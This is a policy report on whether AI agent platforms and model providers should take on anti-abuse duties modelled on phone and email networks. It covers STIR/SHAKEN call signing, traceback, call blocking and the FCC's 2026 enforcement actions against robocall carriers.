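# Should AI agent platforms carry the anti-abuse duties of phone and email networks?

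## How phone calls, email and AI agents reach people, and who could stop abuse

Phone companies and email providers carry messages that other people write, and some of those messages are fraudulent. Since the 1990s, governments and the companies themselves have introduced duties to limit the damage. Depending on the network, a company may have to prove who sent a message, trace a harmful message to its source, refuse bad traffic or pay for the harm. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for someone, such as placing calls, sending messages or running code. The companies that supply agents are newer, but they hold customer accounts much as phone companies do, which raises the question of whether they should have similar duties.

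Americans received 4.2 billion automated phone calls in April 2026, or about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Many were lawful, such as school closure announcements and pharmacy reminders. But Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, and scammers most often made contact by automated text.

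### Three routes to the same victim

Suppose a fraudster wants to tell thousands of people, falsely, that someone has broken into their bank accounts.

To reach people by phone, a fraudster first needs service from an originating provider, the phone company that puts the call on the network. This company knows the most about the caller because it holds the account. It can check whether the customer has a right to the number on display, sign the call digitally to vouch for that number, and turn the customer away or close the account. The call then usually passes through one or more intermediate providers. Each can see the number dialled, the number displayed and the company that handed over the call, but not the customer who made it. An intermediate provider can refuse traffic from a particular company.

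The terminating provider handles the call last and delivers it. It has no relationship with the caller, but it can see patterns across its own subscribers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, gave examples in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019): large bursts of calls in a short time, very short calls, numbers dialled in sequence, and many complaints about one line. The terminating provider can use these patterns to drop a call or label it as likely spam. It cannot learn from call signing why the caller is calling. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the signing system covers only routing data, so a scam call from a correctly displayed number passes the check.

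To send an email, the fraudster writes the message in a mail program, which passes it to a submission server. As defined by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2023), which writes the internet's technical standards, that server either delivers the message or relays it to a transfer server, which delivers it or relays it again. The submission server can require a login, so the sending provider knows which account sent the message and can suspend it. Gellens, in the standard for submission servers, describes rising expectations that they take responsibility for the traffic they originate. Because infected home computers were sending large amounts of spam, many networks blocked their users' machines from sending mail directly to outside servers and required it all to go through the submission server.

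Further along the path, servers often relay mail without authenticating one another, a choice that keeps the system open to anyone. Crocker (2009), in *Email Architecture*, describes a network of many independent operators in which no single company controls the path. The receiving server therefore gets the internet address of the machine that connected to it and a sender address that may be false. Unlike a phone company, it also has access to the message itself, unless the sender encrypted it. The server is free to refuse mail, and Klensin (2015), in *SMTP 521 and 556 Reply Codes*, treats it as ordinary for a mail host to reject particular messages or, in some circumstances, all of them.

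The fraudster can instead use an agent, which makes the fraudster the agent's operator. This usually involves two more companies, a model provider and an agent platform, though sometimes one company does both jobs. The model provider runs an AI model and sells access to it through customer accounts. The agent platform supplies the software and connections that customers use to run agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents built on language models commonly act by issuing commands to tools, which are other pieces of software that fetch data or do something in the world. In a typical arrangement, the operator gives the platform's software an instruction, and the software sends it to the model provider's servers with a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a command to phone a certain number. The software carries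 out the command and reports the result to the model, which picks the next step.

A model provider in this position can see the operator's plan, which no phone company can. The instruction, the draft script and the list of targets may all pass through its servers, and it can decline the request or close the account. But the account may belong to the platform, so the provider may not know who the operator is. The commands also run on other companies' machines, so the provider learns what happened only from what the software sends back. The platform holds the operator's account and can take away a tool. Neither company can stop an operator who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the maker's servers, and connects it to tools at home.

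An agent's action reaches its recipient as ordinary phone or web traffic. A call enters the phone network through an originating provider, which may not know that software is speaking. A website can refuse a request from an internet address, but unless the request carries a signature, the website may not be able to tell whose agent sent it, or that an agent sent it at all. If the agent logs in, the website can tie the action to a user account, though Chan and colleagues point out that some services know their users only by pseudonym. They propose identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. For example, they suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it. That identity need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties,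 for instance for legal action.

### Four duties, and the customer checks behind them

Authentication proves who sent a call, message or request, usually with a digital signature, but not whether the sender means well. Traceback means following a harmful call or action back, company by company, to the customer who started it. Blocking means refusing a single call, a customer or all of another company's traffic. Liability means that a company must pay fines or damages for harm that a customer did or that the company failed to prevent. A safe harbour limits liability for a company that acts in a stated way, for example by blocking a call in good faith, even if the block turns out to be a mistake.

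All four work badly if the company at the start of the chain does not know its customer. A company's signature on a call is weak evidence if the company never checked who was calling, and a trace that ends at a false name does not identify the caller. The "know your customer" duty therefore requires companies to establish who a customer is and what the service is for. The Congressional Research Service describes the American version for voice calls as mandatory but flexible, because the FCC requires phone companies to vet customers but does not prescribe the steps. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on what information a company should have to collect before a new customer can make calls. For text messages, the same vetting is only an industry practice. A related duty, "know your upstream provider", requires a phone company to vet the other phone companies whose traffic it accepts.

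### Why phone companies needed permission to block

Email providers could refuse mail from the start, but phone companies had less freedom to refuse calls because the law treats them as common carriers, which the National Academies' *Broadband* (2002) describes as companies that offer transmission to the public for a fee. In Community Networks' *Transcript* of a podcast on broadband, Barbara Cherry traces the idea to medieval England and stresses that the obligation comes from being in that line of business, not from a contract. In American law, two sections of the communications title of the U.S. Code limit a phone company's freedom to choose which calls to complete. Section 201 requires common carriers to provide service on reasonable request, and section 202 forbids them to discriminate unreasonably.

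People disagreed about how far this restricted the companies. When state attorneys general raised the question in 2014, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, answered in the FTC's *Comments on Public Notice DA 14-1700 Regarding Call Blocking* that no legal barrier stopped carriers from offering blocking technology to their customers. The FCC agreed in 2015. According to the National Law Review's *FCC Declines to Block Call Blocking Technology*, it said customers may choose to have calls blocked, but carriers may not block calls of their own choosing. A year later AT&T's chief executive, Randall Stephenson, still said that the company would not block calls without permission and "the appropriate authority", and that he did not want to be on the front page for blocking a life-saving call. Techdirt, in *AT&T Falsely Blames The FCC For Company's Failure To Block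 Annoying Robocalls* (2016), called this an excuse. Techdirt was right about blocking at the customer's request, but Stephenson had a point about blocking that a phone company starts by itself. The FCC had generally found that unlawful and allowed it only in "rare and limited circumstances", as its notice in the Federal Register (2018) acknowledges.

From early 2018, the FCC let phone companies block calls that displayed certain numbers nobody has a lawful reason to display. These were invalid numbers, numbers that no phone company held, numbers that no subscriber used, and numbers that only receive calls, such as a government helpline's, if the holder had asked for the block. A company that blocked other calls could still be liable for failing to complete them. In 2019 the FCC also let phone companies turn on blocking based on call patterns by default, provided that they explained it to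 customers and let them opt out. The pattern analysis had to be reasonable and neutral between competitors, and the FCC expected companies to provide a contact point for callers whose legitimate calls were blocked.

All of this was still optional. A draft order from the FCC (2020) proposed requiring phone companies to answer certain traceback requests, act against bad traffic and stop customers from originating illegal calls. According to the Congressional Research Service, phone companies have had to block calls from numbers on a reasonable "do not originate" list since December 15, 2025, though a table in the same document gives May 2023. This kind of blocking therefore went from legally doubtful to compulsory within about eight years.

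Unlike a phone company, a company that rents out an AI model does not appear to be bound by the section 201 duty to serve customers, which applies to common carriers in communication by wire or radio. It can therefore be asked to refuse customers without first being released from that duty.

### Kraakman's test for gatekeepers

Freedom to refuse does not settle whether the law should compel refusal. The standard framework for that question comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Gatekeeper liability, as Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined it, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the framework to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

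- Serious misconduct occurs that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the patient whose pharmacy reminder never arrives.

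Illegal robocalls easily meet the condition about penalties. Many of the callers are overseas, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC and the Department of Justice collected none of the penalties imposed in 2023. The department actively pursued collection in two of nine cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. Penalizing the gatekeeper instead does not guarantee payment either. In 2024, a phone company accused of facilitating billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty but did not have to pay it because it lacked the money.

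A company's incentive to stop abuse depends on its role in the network. The terminating provider has some reason to act without being told to, since illegal calls take up its capacity and, by the FCC's estimate, one customer complaint call can cost it more than ten dollars. The originating provider has less reason, because the fraudster is its paying customer. Model providers and agent platforms are in the same position as the originating provider, although a scandal could cost them far more than one account brings in.

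Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, because fraudsters can work around a block. During the FCC's 2017 proceeding, the telecoms company ZipDX objected that callers would display different numbers once phone companies blocked the listed ones. The FCC replied in the Federal Register that it was still worth protecting the numbers most likely to fool people, such as those of the tax authority. Both positions were reasonable, and the same problem affects phone calls, email and AI agents. A fraudster rejected by one originating provider, mail host or model provider can try the next, or switch to an open-weight model. They cannot avoid the victim's own phone company or mailbox provider, but those companies know the least about who is calling or writing. Zittrain anticipated a version of this problem with file-sharing software that needed no central service. He argued that once the natural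 points of control disappear, pressure shifts to the people who write the software.

The burden of gatekeeping depends on what the law requires. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities; bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test; and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A phone company that drops calls from listed numbers is a bouncer, which takes little labour. A model provider that had to judge the purpose of its customers' requests would be closer to a chaperone. That takes more labour and means reading a great deal of innocent people's material. Cortés, of Palermo University in Buenos Aires, doubts that much online misconduct passes Kraakman's test. He gives the example of online piracy, where enforcement also curtails lawful activity, pirates are the first to move elsewhere, and compliance costs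 fall hardest on start-ups.

### The question and the main positions

The question is which of the four duties, if any, model providers and agent platforms should carry, and at which step of the route.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2012) defends the traditional view that users should answer for their own unlawful acts and intermediaries generally should not, because the threat of liability discourages intermediaries from hosting speech. Spier and Van Loo (2025) counter that platforms can profit from bad actors and can now monitor them automatically, so economics no longer justifies shielding platforms broadly from liability. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which is about corporate wrongdoing, is more sceptical of gatekeeper liability. It argues that such liability must deter misconduct at a lower cost than the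 alternatives, which is very hard to show. The FCC's approach to phone companies amounts to a fourth position, in which a regulator imposes specific duties one at a time as the means of carrying them out become available. Chan and colleagues focus on building those means for agents, starting with ways to connect an agent's actions to someone who can answer for them.

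## Signing phone calls to stop false caller ID

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress directed the FCC to make American phone companies adopt a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. Large companies have had to use it since 2021, and companies with 100,000 or fewer lines originally had until mid-2023. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules that also reviews the system's record, the agency moved the later deadline up by a year for small companies without their own network equipment because it found they were a likely source of illegal robocalls.

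The system is meant to stop spoofing, which means showing the recipient a false phone number. Some spoofing is lawful, such as when a business displays its main number on calls from lines that only dial out. The system therefore has to establish whether the caller has a right to use the number, which is harder than checking which line the call came from.

STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the IETF working group that wrote the underlying protocols. The standards body ATIS and the SIP Forum produced SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs), the phone industry's specification for using those protocols.

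### One call from end to end

When a dental clinic phones a patient, the clinic's originating provider sets up the call by sending a message called a SIP INVITE through the network. Before sending it, the provider builds a small token called a PASSporT, which contains the clinic's number, the number dialled, the time and a letter (A, B or C). The provider signs the token with a private key and puts it in the message's Identity header, along with the web address of the matching public key.

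The signature prevents anyone without the private key from forging or altering the token's contents. It does not keep them secret, although the FCC describes signing as encryption. The token includes the time and the number dialled, so a fraudster cannot simply copy it onto a different call.

The header travels with the call through any intermediate providers, which may remove it only for technical reasons or if the header threatens their network's security. The terminating provider fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the provider knows which company vouched for the call and how strongly. It can feed that information into the software that decides whether to deliver, label or block the call.

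The letter is the attestation, the signing company's statement of what it knows about the caller:

- **Level A (full):** the company put the call onto the internet-based phone network, has a direct and authenticated relationship with the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **Level B (partial):** the company put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number. The clinic might get a B if it had its number from one phone company and placed the call through another.
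- **Level C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when it receives calls from abroad. The standard also permits a C when a company cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

The standard leaves each company to set its own policy for verifying a customer's link to a number, and warns that a company's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is. Much of the enforcement was supposed to come from reputation. Terminating providers would learn which signers were careless and trust their calls less, and originating providers would verify customers carefully to avoid this.

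### Who issues certificates and who can revoke them

A signature proves little if anyone can obtain a key that other companies will trust. Each signing company needs a digital certificate, which ties its key to its identity, and three kinds of private organisation control access to certificates. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority sets the policies and chooses the Policy Administrator, currently a company called iconectiv. The Policy Administrator issues permits known as SPC tokens and approves the Certification Authorities, of which there were 11 in April 2026. A phone company presents its permit to one of these authorities to receive certificates, and must present it again to replace them when they expire. It may hire someone else to sign its calls, but the signatures must use the phone company's own certificate, and it must choose the attestation level itself.

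To get a permit, a company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry-assigned company number and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies file their plans against illegal calls. The FCC now acknowledges that meeting these requirements doesn't establish whether a company is a legitimate business. When the agency first required signing, it did not intervene in the governance system because it did not yet know what problems would arise.

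The Governance Authority has rarely revoked permits. It has told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it has permanently revoked permits only from companies that did not pay their fees or report the revenue used to calculate those fees. It has also revoked permits after FCC enforcement actions. When it approached some companies about false attestations, they corrected the problem and kept their permits or got them back. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a Certification Authority, although FCC staff have heard anecdotally that some of these authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates behind false attestations.

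### How many calls arrive signed

Adoption depends heavily on the size of the phone company. TNS (2026), a vendor of call analytics, reports that 85% of voice traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, against 17.5% between smaller ones. The 85% may be slightly high, because in TNS's chart it covers only the large carriers' wireless and wireline calls. The chart's figure for all their calls is 79%, and for their internet phone calls 35%. Smaller and rural carriers often run older equipment and have less money to replace it.

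A second vendor, TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures how many calls are still signed when they arrive. It uses data on calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other phone companies. The signed share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and in May 2026 the FCC cited that fall as a sign that the problem might be getting worse. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that the share has since risen to 54.3%, the highest in more than five years of measurement. Almost half of calls still arrive with no signature for the terminating provider to check.

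### What a level A signature is worth

TransNexus also estimates how many signed calls are robocalls. The last column below is a calculation from the other two.

| Attestation level, July 2026 | Share of calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of all signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.7% | 1.7% | about 36% |
| B | 6.2% | 5.2% | about 20% |
| C | 8.1% | 8.7% | about 44% |

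A level A call was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a level C call, so the letter is informative on average. But level A calls are so common that they still made up over a third of the signed robocalls. The letter is also useless for filtering calls from the worst providers. TransNexus ranked authorised providers by the percentage of their signed calls that it identified as robocalls, and the top ten gave level A to 98.6% of the calls they signed.

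The FCC cites similar figures. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells caller identification services, told the agency that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific robocall originators, as ranked by TransNexus, had level A. Numeracle, which verifies business callers, said that 93.4% of robocall traffic from the most prolific signers had level A, as did 48% of illegal calls.

These percentages don't prove that the signing companies lied. Level A is correct if the phone company knows who the caller is and the caller has the right to use the number, even if the call is an illegal robocall. Calls displaying numbers that could not have belonged to the caller are better evidence of false attestation. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or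 B. A level A signature on such a call must be false, but a level B signature may be accurate because it does not certify the caller's right to use the number.

Invalid numbers are a clearer test of false attestation, because no customer can have a verified right to one. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while carriers outside the top tier did so for 57%. TNS later reported a figure of up to 13% for 2025, without a breakdown by carrier size. Even the lower figures show that false attestation extends beyond a handful of rogue companies.

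### Robocall volume and losses since 2021

Signing has not ended robocalls. There were still 4.2 billion in April 2026, almost five years after the requirement began. It is much harder to tell whether signing has reduced illegal robocalls, because that total includes both lawful and illegal calls and nobody knows what it would have been without signatures.

Reports from victims have other weaknesses. Phone calls accounted for 19% of the fraud reported to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, with a median loss of $1,500 and total losses of $948 million, according to figures the FCC cites. These figures leave out victims who didn't file a report. A survey by Hiya, a call-screening company, found that 15% of respondents had lost money to a phone scam in the previous year, but survey results depend on who answers and what they remember.

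A longer series of calls or complaints would not show whether signing caused any change either. Phone companies began blocking suspicious calls by default around the time signing was introduced, and the FCC also required them to file anti-robocall plans and answer traceback requests. Fraudsters have meanwhile turned to text messages, so complaints about calls could fall even if fraud did not. Comparing large carriers with small ones, whose signing rates are very different, would be hard to interpret because large carriers also spend more on call analytics, which could explain a lower rate of scam calls among their subscribers. The monthly vendor data are little help so far. In July 2026, the signed share reached a record while the robocall rate stayed about the same as in June, but one month is too short to draw a conclusion.

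The FCC does not have its own estimate of the reduction in illegal calls. In its 2026 notice, it asks commenters how it should make one and what data it could use.

### How bad calls get past the system

The simplest way to avoid a signature is to send the call through a network that drops it. The Identity header, which carries the signature, exists only in internet-based call set-up. Older networks use time-division multiplexing, which has no place for the header, so a call that crosses one old segment arrives unsigned even if the equipment at both ends is modern. The law exempts these networks from STIR/SHAKEN. Phone companies also commonly send calls by the cheapest route, whatever technology it uses.

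Some of the loss may be deliberate. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers use the older connections to strip out signatures and avoid blocking. TransNexus noted that a company choosing such a route could claim to comply with the signing rules while remaining unaccountable for its calls. The telecoms company ZipDX reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of traces, which suggests that about 35% were unsigned at the start. No one has established how much of this is due to evasion and how much to old equipment or cheap routing. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed requiring companies that keep older networks to adopt authentication methods designed for them. The proposal was still pending in May 2026.

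The second weakness is that the originating providers, which sign the calls, have little financial reason to be strict. Numeracle told the FCC that they are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A provider that investigates its customers risks losing them to one that does not, and giving calls a higher attestation than they deserve helps them get through. The provider that gave level A to the fake Biden robocalls in 2024 relied only on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

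Honest companies make mistakes too, because they may lack the information they need. A business can get its numbers from one company and place calls through another, whose own records don't show who holds those numbers. Or the caller may buy service from a reseller, a company that sells phone service over someone else's network. The originating provider signs the call but knows only the reseller, and there may be several more resellers between that one and the caller.

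The FCC calls the lack of specific rules the "primary cause" of improper attestations, but a paragraph later it says the main driver is the presence of bad phone companies. The second explanation better fits the evidence on the worst offenders. A company that puts level A on almost every call, even though robocalls make up an unusually large share of its traffic, is unlikely to be confused about the standard. Vague rules more plausibly explain the errors at large carriers, which have less to gain from a few more calls.

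When a call comes from abroad, the first American company to receive it, called the gateway provider, usually has no relationship with the caller, so level C is the accurate rating. But that rating does not help the terminating provider tell a scammer from a relative on holiday. Fraudsters can also make foreign calls look domestic. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that illegal callers typically set up American phone companies to start their calls, then connect the victim to an overseas call centre through a second internet call. Others use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place foreign calls as if they were local. TNS estimates that more than 15% of calls tagged as spam were linked to such operations.

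The industry is working on a way to authenticate calls across borders. The FCC has asked whether it would have enough jurisdiction to deal with misuse, and whether the scheme might give fraudulent foreign calls a signature that makes them look trustworthy.

Finally, a scammer may not need to spoof. A caller who rents numbers lawfully, for instance through a reseller, can receive an accurate level A attestation, then rent new numbers when people start blocking the old ones. In a separate proceeding on its numbering rules, the FCC (2026) singled out resellers that use phone numbers in "some of the most extensive illegal robocalling schemes". Stricter attestation would not catch these callers unless the checks behind it also covered how they planned to use the numbers.

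### The case for signatures anyway

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN accept much of this criticism. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, told the FCC that inconsistent signing could reduce the system's value, but that the system still plays an important part alongside other measures. Unified Office, a communications company, argued for addressing false level A signatures through stronger oversight rather than abandoning the framework.

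Signing makes calls easier to trace, because a valid signature identifies the company that signed and makes it hard for that company to deny its role later. This is true even if the attestation is false, such as when a company gives a spoofed call level A.

The signatures also help with labelling calls, because software can combine the attestation level with calling patterns and complaints. The signer's identity may be more useful than the attestation level. TransNexus could rank the worst signers only because they had signed their calls. A terminating provider can keep the same kind of record and distrust level A from a company with a bad history, much as the system's designers intended. ZipDX has suggested letting mobile subscribers send calls from suspect signers straight to voicemail, where a legitimate caller could leave a message. That seems a sensible way to use imperfect information,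 since wrongly sending a call to voicemail would harm the caller less than blocking it.

Some mistakes affect people who are already at a disadvantage. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter places phone calls for Deaf users. It told the FCC that its phone company planned to give these calls level C, which could lead other companies to block them or mark them as spam. Sorenson, another relay company, asked that calls from certified relay services automatically get level A. The FCC has asked whether bad actors could exploit such an exception.

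### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

On May 20, 2026, the FCC voted to propose much more detailed rules. A law firm's alert, *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026), called the greater oversight of call authentication a "significant shift from prior FCC involvement".

The proposals would write the three attestation levels into the FCC's rules and specify what a company must do before using them. For level A or B, the company would have to meet the FCC's requirements for vetting the customer or upstream phone company. For level A, it would also need an acceptable way of verifying the number. For example, it could have assigned the number to the customer, or it could rely on a delegate certificate, which the company that supplied the number issues to show that the customer may use it. A customer's general promise to use only its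 own numbers would not be enough.

The FCC would forbid companies from deliberately attesting too high or too low. ZipDX says some companies use a lower level to attract less scrutiny. The FCC would also forbid selling better attestations or lowering them to punish a customer, though it asks for evidence that either practice is widespread.

Under the proposal, resellers that serve callers directly would have to choose the attestation level, and the originating provider would sign accordingly. This would give the decision to the company that knows the caller. But as the FCC itself points out, an originating provider might have to sign at level A without knowing whether the caller has any right to the number. The proposal would also move the conflict of interest to the reseller, so it depends on someone checking resellers properly.

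Other proposals deal with missing signatures. They would bar phone companies from deliberately routing a call over an older network when they could use one that keeps the signature. Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over an internet connection and display an American number, except emergency and other public safety calls. Gateway providers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad. Intermediate providers would have to sign calls from older networks, at level C, before passing them on over the internet. The FCC asks whether these rules would drive bad companies to connect only through older networks, which seems a real danger as long as those connections remain available.

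The Governance Authority would have to vet companies before issuing permits, and apply the new policies to existing permit holders within six months of the rules taking effect. It would receive information from call analytics companies and the industry group that traces calls, and would have to act on evidence even without a formal complaint. The FCC suggests ten business days as a possible deadline and asks whether flagrant cases should bring immediate suspension. Certification Authorities would also face vetting, investigation and removal. Companies that are refused a permit could appeal to the FCC, as companies that lose one already can.

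These changes would reinforce one another. A phone company that loses its certificates today may still find others that will take its unsigned calls. If those others had to block unsigned internet calls, revocation would cut off much of the company's access to the network. Revocation would also work without anyone collecting a fine, which matters because the government has collected few robocall penalties. The FCC nonetheless proposes a base penalty of $1,000 per call for improper attestations and for breaches of the rules on unsigned calls. A company that had no exemption and failed to implement STIR/SHAKEN would face a base penalty of $2,500, and the FCC would treat the failure as a continuing violation.

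The FCC changed its proposals somewhat before the vote. Its *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a draft published on April 29, proposed repealing both remaining hardship extensions from the signing requirement, one for companies that cannot obtain a permit and one for small satellite phone companies. On May 13 the Satellite Industry Association asked the FCC to remove or revise the satellite part. The adopted version proposes repealing only the first extension and asks for comments on the satellite extension.

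None of the attestation or revocation proposals appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The FCC proposed that the rules take effect at least 12 months after publication of a final order, so on that timetable they could not apply before December 2027.

In July the FCC proposed further changes to its database of phone companies (FCC, 2026, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*). In September it asked for comments on a public scorecard that would rate phone companies on how well they protect consumers from illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

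In November the FCC adopted rules on who can obtain phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new national security certifications for internet phone companies that want direct access to American numbers, including companies that already have it. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on November 19 to bar several Chinese telecom companies from such access. These rules govern the supply of numbers, which attestation cannot control, but leave the standards for signing calls unchanged.

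## Tracing illegal calls and cutting off the phone companies that carry them

A signature identifies the phone company that vouched for a call, but not the customer who made it. Finding the customer requires a traceback, which the Industry Traceback Group conducts in the United States. USTelecom, the phone companies' trade association, established the group. The FCC registers a single organisation to conduct tracebacks, and no other organisation applied in 2024, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

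The results can lead the FCC to cut a phone company off from the American network.

### How a traceback works

Suppose a woman who uses YouMail, a voicemail service, flags a recorded message that falsely claims to come from her bank. YouMail sends the recording and the call details to the Traceback Group. Other trace requests come from phone companies on the group's steering committee, law enforcement, and organisations that scammers impersonate, such as banks and hospitals. These impersonated organisations may have to pay a fee. The group can also start a trace itself. Its staff check that the source is credible, that the calls look fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that the case deserves the group's limited resources.

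The group then uses an online portal to notify the woman's phone company, the terminating provider. That company finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that handed it over. Each company named does the same in turn, until the trace reaches the originating provider, which knows its customer, or a dead end, such as a company that does not reply. No company has to know the whole route, because each needs only its own records and an incentive to reply.

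For years, the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission or another agency had to send a separate subpoena to each company that had carried a call, and investigators could not know whom to ask next until they had the previous answer. In May 2021 an FCC rule began requiring phone companies to answer traceback requests promptly, and since January 8, 2024, they have had to answer within 24 hours. If a call passed through five companies and each took the full day, the trace would take five days.

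The whole process can take longer, because time may pass between the call and the first request. *In the Matter of Advantage Investors llc* (2026), an August FCC order against nine companies, lists 51 unanswered requests with the time of each call. The requests reached the companies between 20 hours and 20 days after the calls. These were all failed traces, so the delays may not be typical. The FCC does not seem to know how long a traceback usually takes, since it asked commenters that question in July 2026.

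After a successful trace, the originating provider may warn the caller or close the account. The Traceback Group can also refer the case to federal agencies or state attorneys general, with details of the caller and the phone companies that helped the caller. The FCC cites tracebacks as evidence when it warns a phone company about illegal traffic.

### What the traces found in 2024

The group started 3,606 traces of suspected unlawful robocalls in 2024, 131 fewer than in 2023. Over the same period, its traces of live calls, in which a person speaks and the displayed number appears to be false, rose from 607 to 1,408. Callers make billions of robocalls a month, but a single campaign can involve millions of nearly identical calls, so one trace can reveal the source of all of them.

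The originating provider warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed traces, down from 84% the year before. The FCC offers no explanation for the drop. The figure is a poor measure of how many callers lost their service, because it combines warnings with closed accounts and excludes incomplete traces.

The traces identified 714 American and foreign phone companies, 275 of which had never appeared in a trace before. New companies keep appearing partly because they are easy to start. An internet phone company can operate with a few staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and a virtual office. Wholesale calls are also cheap. The FCC puts rates for calls to American mobile phones at less than a cent a minute, and many companies bill in six-second steps, so a million answered six-second calls would cost less than $1,000.

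### A database that works like a licence

Since 2021 phone companies have had to file in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and the FCC has gradually extended the duty to every company that handles a call. A company must describe its business, state whether it signs calls, and submit a plan for preventing illegal robocalls. It must also promise, under penalty of perjury, to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. Other phone companies may accept calls directly from it only if its filing appears in the database.

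A phone company therefore needs a filing to connect to other companies' networks. There were 10,872 filers on April 21, 2026, and more than 11,000 filings by July. The system also gives the FCC some influence over foreign phone companies, because it can tell American companies not to take their calls.

Getting this licence mostly involves filling in a form. One company uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of its robocall plan. The FCC also suspects that some filings are dummies, created so that companies can quickly start again under another name if they lose their licence.

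In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why it should not remove them. In August 2025 it issued two orders removing 1,388 filings that lacked required information. Those orders account for nearly all of the more than 1,400 removals the FCC has counted since January 2025, so the total mainly reflects deficient paperwork. Some of the companies may have carried scam calls, but the FCC did not remove them for that reason.

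### From a warning letter to a blocking order

The FCC has two ways to cut off a phone company. The first begins when the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sends the company a notice identifying suspicious traffic. The company must investigate promptly, report back, and either stop the traffic or explain why it was legal. If it does not comply, the bureau issues an initial order giving it a last chance. If it still doesn't comply, a final order requires the companies that take calls directly from it to stop accepting them, starting 30 days later.

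The second way starts with a deficiency in the company's filing. The bureau notifies the company and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If the company doesn't, the bureau issues an order allowing another 14 days, then removes the filing if the problem remains. Breaking a promise to answer traceback requests counts as a deficiency.

Removal takes effect much faster than a final order about traffic. In March 2026, the FCC issued both orders against Belthrough, which had not responded to its notice or initial order. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), other companies had 30 days to stop taking Belthrough's calls under the traffic order, but only two business days under the removal order. They could also have stopped sooner than 30 days if they found that Belthrough had failed to deal with illegal traffic.

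A phone company that blocks calls on its own judgement risks blocking lawful ones. In July 2020 the FCC created two safe harbours for companies that block calls. One covers blocking based on reasonable analysis, and the other covers blocking a provider that has failed to act after an FCC warning. Both protect against liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules, but not necessarily against a claim for breach of contract. Calls to 911 must still go through, even from a company that has lost its filing.

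### Eight companies cut off in November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight phone companies from the database for ignoring traceback requests and gave the rest of the industry two days to block them (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The eight companies were Advantage Investors, Sunstreamnetwork, Quantum Link VOIP, Summit Industries, Scissortail Communications, Globe Tech Solutions, Alpha Stream and MMN Tech.

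The violation was easy to prove, but removal was slow. Advantage Investors ignored 12 requests between late February and early March 2024. The FCC sent its first notice to all eight companies on September 29, 2025, with 14 days to respond. Its next order came 11 months later, on August 27, 2026, and gave them another 14 days. Removal followed 11 weeks after that. Advantage Investors stayed in the database for more than two and a half years after it first missed the one-day deadline for answering a request.

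The companies' deadlines added up to four weeks of the 13 months between the first notice and removal. Most of the delay was the FCC's, so the agency could act much faster without giving companies less time to defend themselves.

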